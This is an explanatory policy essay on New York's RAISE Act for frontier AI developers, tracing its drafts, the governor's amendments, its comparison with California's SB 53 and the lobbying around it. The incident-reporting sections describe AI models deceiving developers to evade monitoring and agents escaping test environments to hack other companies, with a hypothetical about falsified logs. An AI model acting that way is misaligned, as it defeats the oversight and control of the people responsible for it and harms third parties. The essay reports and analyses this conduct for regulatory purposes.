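# New York's RAISE Act as a test of incremental frontier AI legislation

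## What the RAISE Act asked for and how it passed the legislature

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

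Some people who worry about catastrophic harm from AI would press legislators for strong controls from the start. Others favour incremental legislation, which imposes limited duties now in the hope that legislators will add stronger ones later. The RAISE Act is a useful case because its sponsors openly took the incremental route. Gounardes told the Senate that the bill was a "significant first step". Bores said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* that he would count it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. The successive drafts are also public, so anyone can check what the sponsors gave up.

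### Frontier models and the computation threshold

The law concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators have mostly settled on a test based on the amount of computation used in training. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, through arithmetic operations that the developer can count. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that number, so developers run many thousands of chips at once, at great expense.

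Such a threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, while nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. A high threshold also leaves out nearly all startups. But computation is only a proxy for danger, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Developers can also use knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to give a model well below the threshold much of the larger model's ability. Bores's bill covered some distilled models from the start. *NY State has a new frontier model bill quick takes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identified this as the bill's biggest difference from earlier bills of the kind.

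### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 was the best known of those earlier bills. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors every year. Opponents said it would burden startups and developers who release their models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

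The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes the New York bill as modelled on SB 1047 and intentionally narrowed to avoid similar opposition. For example, it had no shutdown requirement, and its main duties began when a developer deployed a model rather than when it started training one. But Bores kept a test of size and cost, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 applied almost unchanged to the New York bill.

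In September 2025, three months after the New York vote, Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under it, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Hochul later used SB 53 as the base for her rewrite.

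### Chapter amendments

She could do that because, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a New York governor first requests a bill that has passed both houses and then has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The request can come long after passage. The RAISE Act's history in Open States' *S 6953* (2025) puts its delivery to the governor on 9 December 2025, almost six months after the legislature passed it.

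The governor can bargain during that interval. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the process, which is called a chapter amendment. The governor agrees on changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor, then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second bill to make the changes. These can be technical corrections or can remove most of the original bill's substance. Because the governor can still veto the bill during the talks, she has considerable leverage over its sponsors. The RAISE Act's second bill repealed the entire June text and replaced it with a new article.

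### Bores's four demands

When Bores introduced the bill he released a memo, which MultiState quotes, on what AI laboratories should have to do. It had four items:

1. Have a safety plan.
2. Have a third party review the plan.
3. Not fire employees who flag risks.
4. Disclose major security incidents.

By then, Bores had been circulating the bill for months among the companies it would govern. He told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all of the major developers in August 2024, a month before the SB 1047 veto, and got back "red lines", meaning marked-up objections. A second draft in December drew another round. An earlier law of his, which limited employers' claims to inventions their workers make in their own time, had also accommodated the industry. On *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded while the bill was still in committee, he said he had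 copied California's version of that law exactly, and the technology industry supported it because it meant no additional work.

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. After receiving more proposed edits, the sponsors amended the bill in May and June. The Senate reprinted it on 3 June and again on 9 June, three days before the vote.

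The March printing of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained all four items. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to their unredacted documents. The auditor would have listed any breaches, judged whether the staff responsible for compliance had real authority, and signed a report for the developer to publish with redactions. A separate section would have barred retaliation against employees who had reasonable cause to think the company's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of mass harm, even if the company was breaking no law. This protection covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000.

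Both provisions were gone from the bill by 9 June. On whistleblowers, Bores explained that in his office's view New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct. That is a fair answer for staff in New York but a weaker one for the industry as a whole, since most of the major developers are in California, as MultiState points out, and a New York labor statute is of doubtful use to engineers there. SB 53 later covered part of that gap.

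MultiState does not explain why the audit requirement was dropped. The developers' red lines are a likely reason, because the audit would have given an outsider full access to the company, but this is a guess. Bores openly discussed the cuts to the bill on 24 June, when he explained the amendments on the radio programme Capitol Pressroom, in *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

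Other changes were less visible. In March the maximum fine was 5% of what the developer had spent on computation to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for repeat violations. In June it became a flat $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations. This lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised it for those that had spent less. The maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion, and doubled to $10 million for one that had spent $100 million. The sponsors also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when someone else misused its model. The March text required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and that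 better design or security could have prevented it. A few edits made the bill stricter. For instance, the June text also required developers to test whether a model could evade its developer's control.

### What the June bill required

The legislature passed the 9 June printing of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), referred to here as the June bill. It applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. A frontier model was one that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation to train, or a model distilled from one of those at a cost above $5 million. The cost calculation included only the final training run, at published cloud prices, so it left out salaries and failed experiments. Nathan Labenz,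 who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, put the number of companies affected in the high single digits or perhaps low double digits.

The bill covered any frontier model that developers built, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. A company that bought the full rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties.

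All the duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. On the Assembly floor, Jacob Blumencranz, a Republican, asked about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. Bores replied that existing liability law would deal with that case afterwards. The threshold only marked the extreme cases that developers had to plan for in advance.

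Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity, and its procedure for testing whether the model was dangerous, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The state set no technical standard, so the developer chose its own methods, subject to general terms like "reasonable" and "appropriately". The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish it, but could redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. The attorney general could demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

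Several large companies had already promised much of this, including safety plans and adversarial testing, to the Biden administration and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," Bores told Andrews. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes argued that legislation was still needed because no law held companies to those promises and a company under commercial pressure could drop them.

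The developer also had to keep records of its tests and results while the model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing. This provision made more sense in March, when the bill still required an audit. After the audit requirement was removed, the bill gave no third party a right to see the records.

The bill required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to believe that one had occurred. A safety incident was either actual critical harm or one of four events that gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use. The report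 needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified and a plain description.

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* describes the RAISE Act as "primarily a transparency bill", which fits the duties described so far but not two others. A developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores summarised the ban as covering models that companies' own tests find too dangerous. The bill's wording was broader. It did not refer to the developer's tests, so a company that had tested badly or interpreted its results too favourably could still have been in breach. "Deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except to develop it, evaluate it or comply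 with the law.

Only the attorney general, not private citizens, could sue under the bill. The attorney general could seek the fines or a court order without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

### The votes

Both houses voted on the bill on 12 June 2025, after what City & State's *Albany Agenda* (2025) called "intense, last-minute lobbying" by technology companies. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), a stenographic record, shows no debate on the bill. Gounardes explained his vote, and the bill passed the Senate 58 to 1. Republicans voted for it 21 to 0 and Democrats 37 to 1. Jeremy Cooney of Rochester, who cast the only vote against it, did not explain why. Gounardes somewhat oversold the bill when he told colleagues that AI companies needed government to help them have a "pull-the-plug contingency plan" and that the bill was doing this, since it contained no shutdown requirement.

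The bill met more opposition in the Assembly. Bores answered questions for about an hour and a half, including several from Republicans who asked why this was a matter for a state. He agreed that a federal law would be better. The Assembly then passed the bill by 119 to 22, with Democrats voting 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22. The votes in both chambers exceeded the two-thirds of members that New York requires to override a veto, though the legislature very rarely attempts an override.

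## A duty to disclose or a ban on unsafe release: what the governor's amendments changed

Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to drop its ban on releasing dangerous models and rewrite the rest to focus on disclosure.

Under a duty to disclose, a developer has to publish its safety plan and test results, but it may release the model whatever the tests found. Customers, journalists and legislators can react to what it publishes, but they don't decide whether the model is released. A ban on unsafe release makes it illegal to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and a court can stop the release. The ban works even if nobody reads the developer's documents. But somebody has to decide how much risk is unreasonable, for a technology whose dangers are hard to measure, and a developer may not learn that it broke the law until it is in court. The June bill contained both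 kinds of rule. The final law relies on disclosure and also requires the largest developers to follow their own safety plans.

### The December negotiations

Hochul had until 20 December 2025 to act on the bill. In the week it reached her, she proposed replacing its entire text with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* and Axios confirmed in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The big developers would have to obey SB 53 in California anyway, so a copy would have added little except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill.

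Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer, and the legislators would not accept it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the talks looked deadlocked before the legislators won some changes. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and that period would also start once they had good reason to believe an incident had happened. Their safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while SB 53 requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York would create an office to administer the law. The maximum fine for repeat violations would be $3 million, although Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

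The wording changes matter less than the shorter deadline. The phrase "in detail" gives New York a basis for rejecting a vague document, so Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is not quite right to call the two states' frameworks identical. But a developer can satisfy both states with one sufficiently detailed document.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In the accompanying memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected that the June bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That is a fair complaint about the release ban, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk. But it does not explain why the amendments also dropped the $100 million spending test, the clause on distilled models and the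 $10 million fine, which were all specific. Uniformity with California is a better explanation for those cuts. Hochul stressed it in her public statement, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), calling the law "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

### What the final law requires

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) forms Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law and has two tiers of duties. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state.

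A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In this framework, the company must explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects its model weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It must summarise its risk assessments and their results in its transparency reports. Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

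Bores demanded outside review, but the amended act requires the developer only to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The table compares the final law with the June bill and with SB 53 as enacted (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

| | June bill | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
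| Release ban | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No |
| Incident trigger | Critical harm, or listed events showing increased risk of it | Injury, catastrophic harm, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer | Same as SB 53 |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
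| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Distilled models | Included if distillation from a frontier model cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
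| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; DIGIT receives reports and penalises failure to register |
| Rulemaking power | None | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | General, including possible new reporting duties |

DIGIT is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

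Some of the governor's changes made the law stricter. The lower casualty threshold would cover Blumencranz's example of a plane with 87 passengers, if the model brought it down in one of the ways the law lists. Other edits narrowed the same definition. All the harm must now come from a single incident. For a model acting without human oversight, the June bill covered any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The final law instead covers cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, and has a separate category for models that evade human control.

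Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". It is stronger than California's SB 53 on reporting speed, repeat fines and rulemaking. But it has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protection for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

### When a developer's own tests show danger

Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and that the available safeguards leave an unreasonable risk. Under the June bill, releasing the model would have been illegal. The attorney general could have asked a court to block the release and impose a fine of up to $10 million.

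Under the final law, whether a large developer may release such a model depends on what it wrote in its own framework. The developer must comply with that framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. A promise not to release such a model without certain safeguards is therefore binding. But if the framework requires only that senior managers review the results before deciding, the company can release the model after that review, whatever the results. The law lists the topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety.

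The developer can also change the commitments in its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, but the law doesn't require it to wait for publication before acting on the change. Read literally, the law would allow a company to weaken its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change three weeks later.

The company would still have to publish a transparency report no later than the release, summarising the test results, although it could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A materially misleading report would be a separate violation unless the company had acted reasonably and in good faith. The amended act is an advance on the voluntary promises that companies made to the Biden administration and in Seoul, because the state can now fine a company for ignoring its published framework,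 though not for writing a weak one that covers the required topics in enough detail.

### Companies and models outside the thresholds

The switch from spending to revenue matters most for a company that has raised a great deal of money and sold nothing. Under the June bill, such a company that spent $150 million on the final training run of one model would have faced every duty if the run exceeded 10^26 operations. None of the duties would have applied if it had divided the money equally among three models, because each frontier model had to cost more than $100 million.

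Under the final law, the same company is a frontier developer if one of its models exceeds 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. Unless it has affiliates with enough revenue, it is not a large frontier developer, so it does not need a framework or have to publish any risk assessment. It must still publish the basic transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours. But the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use that section to fine the company for failing to do so.

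The revenue test is easy to check and spares young companies much paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger because a model is no safer when its developer has few customers. City & State pointed out that AI companies can attract billions in investment while earning little, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenues. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

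The amendments also removed the distillation clause, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The sponsors had included the clause partly to reach companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly used the technique. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook".

The final law, however, counts computation more broadly than the June bill. It adds together the computation used in the original training run, any later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The June bill had no rule for adding up these stages. Under the final law, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. A small firm that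 fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the firm itself must have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold.

Even this generous count could miss models of the kind legislators had in mind. Suppose a company with ample revenue improves its training methods and builds one of the world's most capable models with 9 × 10^25 operations. That model is below the threshold, so it is not a frontier model in New York. If the company has also trained a model above the threshold, it must register and publish a framework, but the framework has to apply only to models above the threshold. The company would not have to report an incident involving the model below it to the state.

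The June bill shared this weakness, and its $100 million cost requirement would have excluded even more models as computation became cheaper, though its distillation clause might have covered some of them. DIGIT probably cannot lower the threshold by regulation, because the legislature set it in the statute, but it can recommend a change in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions a year earlier.

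### The size of the fines

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that the main duties apply to, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The June bill's $10 million and $30 million fines would have been 2% and 6%. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01%, or less than an hour's revenue.

The fines apply per violation, so several breaches could cost a company more. But a company that expects to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a week early would not change its plans over a $1 million fine. It might worry more about publicity, or about how a broken promise would look in a later lawsuit. The final law also removes the attorney general's express power in the June bill to seek a court order, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

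Only one rule in the final law can bar a company from developing or deploying frontier models, and it is a filing requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The company must also pay a share of DIGIT's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share.

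### Incidents that injure nobody

The final law has four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

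Lapowsky reported that Hochul's text would require disclosure only after harm had occurred. That overlooks deception but is right about the other three.

Events in 2026 tested the definition before the law took effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that several developers' AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. In July, agents escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no injuries were reported.

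Under the June bill, the developer would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face escape, assuming the agents ran on a frontier model. The agents acted on their own, controls failed, and an unplanned intrusion into another company's systems is fairly strong evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Under the final law, the escape was probably not a critical safety incident. With no injury and no damage on a catastrophic scale, it would qualify only if it involved deception. An agent that escapes its test environment by finding a software flaw has defeated a control but has not necessarily deceived anyone. If the agent also falsified its logs to hide its actions, the case for reporting would be much stronger. The developer might reply that the test was meant to provoke such behaviour, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer.

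The state might still learn of such an escape through the quarterly summaries, if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk from internal use. DIGIT could also try to require reports of near misses, using its power to consider additional reporting requirements. A developer could then argue in court that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition. California's law, which has the same definition, gives its officials no comparable power.

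### Preparations for enforcement

DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law was due to take effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

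Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. In September, according to Spangler, her office had publicised a portal where technology workers could report information about dangerous AI development. The portal does not by itself protect those workers from retaliation.

The public will see little of what developers report. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from New York's public records law, as they are from California's. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. DIGIT's annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated incident information. With perhaps ten companies reporting, the office may find it hard to publish anything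 informative without revealing which company it concerns.

Outsiders will therefore depend on officials to use the reports. DIGIT must review developers' incident reports and consider passing them to the attorney general, and it may share them with other government bodies. The law does not require it to do anything further or give it the power to make a developer fix a fault or withdraw a model after an incident. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would let more officials spot a pattern across incidents, though they would still need their own legal powers to act on it.

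## Political feasibility: who opposed the bill and whether its modesty helped

A proposal is politically feasible if it can become law and stay in force. The RAISE Act needed enough public support for legislators to vote for it safely, a majority in each chamber, the governor's signature, an industry willing to tolerate the result, and a federal government that could not or would not override it. Bores and Gounardes gave up audits and whistleblower protection before the vote, but it is not obvious which of these conditions those concessions helped meet.

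The bill's modesty may not have made much difference to the legislative votes. Both chambers passed the June bill by more than two-thirds, but California's legislature had also passed the stricter SB 1047. In both states, getting the governor's approval was harder than passing the legislature.

### Public support

The pollster Matthew Shelter reported in *NEW POLL* (2025) that 84% of New York voters supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. His firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025, about three weeks before the sponsors finished amending the bill. The article is labelled "sponsored content", but Shelter does not name the sponsor or give the wording of the question. He describes the bill as making companies test for catastrophic risks such as "disruptions to our power grid". If respondents read a similar description and no opposing argument,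 a large majority is unsurprising. Shelter also reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters, which is hard to reconcile with 84% overall unless support was much lower among the remaining voters.

The poll is still decent evidence that the bill was not unpopular, but it is poor evidence that voters would punish a governor for weakening it. Shelter found that 64% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the bill, but the pollster had just asked them to think about it. AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, as Rogelberg reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

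### The opponents' arguments

The loudest opponent was the American Innovators Network (AIN), a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, a web page urging New Yorkers to demand a veto, AIN argued that the bill would crush startups. It said the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life, including all the research behind a model, so that every startup would eventually cross it. The June bill did count spending across years, but only on computation for frontier models' final training runs.

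AIN also warned that the bill covered distilled models costing as little as $5 million. But a company had no duties until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million. A startup making only distilled models at $6 million each would have had to make 17 before it had any duties under the bill. Bores rightly pointed to the same threshold in reply to the general charge.

The AI Alliance, which represents open-source AI developers, had a better objection. These developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can modify a model and the developer cannot recall it. The Alliance told legislative leaders that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control and would effectively block open frontier models in New York. The sponsors had already limited a developer's responsibility for other people's misuse to foreseeable and preventable cases.

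That protects a developer from freak events. It helps less with open models, because anyone can foresee that some users will remove the safeguards. The June bill might have left no legal way to release a sufficiently dangerous open model. People who fear such models would say that was the bill's purpose. Hochul removed the release ban. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, notes that her approval memorandum also lets developers describe the limits of their knowledge about incidents involving models that unaffiliated parties have modified.

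The Alliance also called computation an outdated measure for deciding which models to regulate. The measure is crude, but the capable models it misses are a reason to extend the bill rather than reject it. AIN predicted that more efficient training would bring small developers over the threshold, but efficiency lowers the cost of training a given model and so makes it less likely to reach a threshold set in dollars. The sponsors included the distillation clause to cover some of the capable models that fall below the threshold, and AIN attacked that clause too.

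The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the discretion the bill gave the executive. Its *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* gets several details of the bill wrong, such as putting the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100. But it is right on its main point, that legislators had not defined an "unreasonable risk", so much depended on how the attorney general read the phrase. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, also found some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

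Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society pointed out in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that many laws rely on the word "reasonable". The attorney general would also have had to persuade a judge. Hochul's rewrite is an odd remedy for too much discretion, because it removed the vague standard but gave DIGIT a general power to make rules.

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress saw no "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", and AIN said that the bill duplicated safeguards many developers already had. Bores answered that companies had broken the spirit of their promises to the White House by skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety reports. AIN's complaint about duplication also weakens its complaint about cost. If the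 leading developers already did most of what the bill required, complying would cost them little extra, and the bill exempted nearly everyone else.

### The patchwork argument and the divided industry

The most damaging objection was that developers would face a patchwork of state rules. Both sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better. Gounardes doubted that Congress could pass one, and Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". That was a good answer while the choice was between New York's bill and nothing. After Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, opponents could ask Hochul to copy California's law instead, which sounded much more reasonable than asking for a veto.

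Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, said in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that if New York's framework resembled California's, "we've just created a national standard". Tech:NYC was less hostile than AIN. According to Lapowsky's sources, the group had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and Hochul's first rewrite went further than the group had asked.

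OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law that Hochul signed. Supporting it meant accepting few new obligations, since they already had to meet most of the same requirements in California.

Transformer found that AIN had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. One of them, with the firm J Strategies, included recruiting local people and organising petitions. AIN also spent more than $100,000 from June onwards on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 of this on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times, and a similar amount on Facebook ads, some of which gave viewers a form letter to send to Governor Hochul. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article in The Verge, reports that the AI Alliance also ran advertisements, and that more than 150 parents wrote to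 Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

These are small sums for the companies and investors involved. AIN's known spending was about a third of the maximum fine for a first violation under the final law.

The sponsors' consultations did not prevent this campaign. Bores said that some developers who received his drafts engaged seriously with them, while certain Californian venture capital groups declined to comment and later spent heavily to kill the bill. Concessions are much less likely to win over an investor who opposes state regulation of AI in principle than a company that wants to bargain about the text.

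### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

One explanation for Hochul's rewrite is that she feared Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In December, it released its first attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week that Hochul sent legislators her rewrite. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," an anonymous source who had seen the rewrite told Lapowsky. Fox News reported that Bores called the attacks "a message to the governor", who faced re-election in 2026.

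This is plausible, but the source was guessing and Bores was not neutral. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hochul's staff had probably begun preparing the rewrite before the ad appeared, although they had known about the super PAC's money for months.

Campaign donations are another possible motive. David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, had both held recent fundraisers for Hochul. But Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul delayed acting on the bill to collect from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". That denial proves little, since any governor's office would make it. Still, donations from both sides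 cannot easily explain why she favoured one of them.

Hochul's wish to match California is the explanation with the best evidence, because her first proposal was nearly a copy of SB 53. Fear of the industry could also explain that proposal, since a law that the big developers already had to obey was about the safest text she could have chosen. And she cannot have been fully committed to uniformity, because she accepted several departures from SB 53 after legislators refused the copy.

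Hochul did not accept the June bill as written, despite its modesty. That modesty may have helped avert a veto, but California's SB 53 probably helped more. Transformer reported in October 2025 that insiders thought a veto unlikely, especially now that California had acted, and expected pressure to weaken the bill instead.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores was the first politician whom Leading the Future named as a target, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. He was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. In its first ad, Leading the Future said that his bill would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The group later accepted the amended law (Newsday, 2026) but kept attacking Bores and calling his views extreme. This suggests that proposing a modest bill may not spare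 its sponsor from attack.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. By Rogelberg's count, super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him. Roughly $13 million of that support came from the Public First network, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Anthropic had given Public First $20 million, and Bores's rivals called him a pawn in a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, replied that it had raised $30 million from other sources before Anthropic contributed.

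Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote. Bores came within a few thousand votes of him, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group for AI safety rules.

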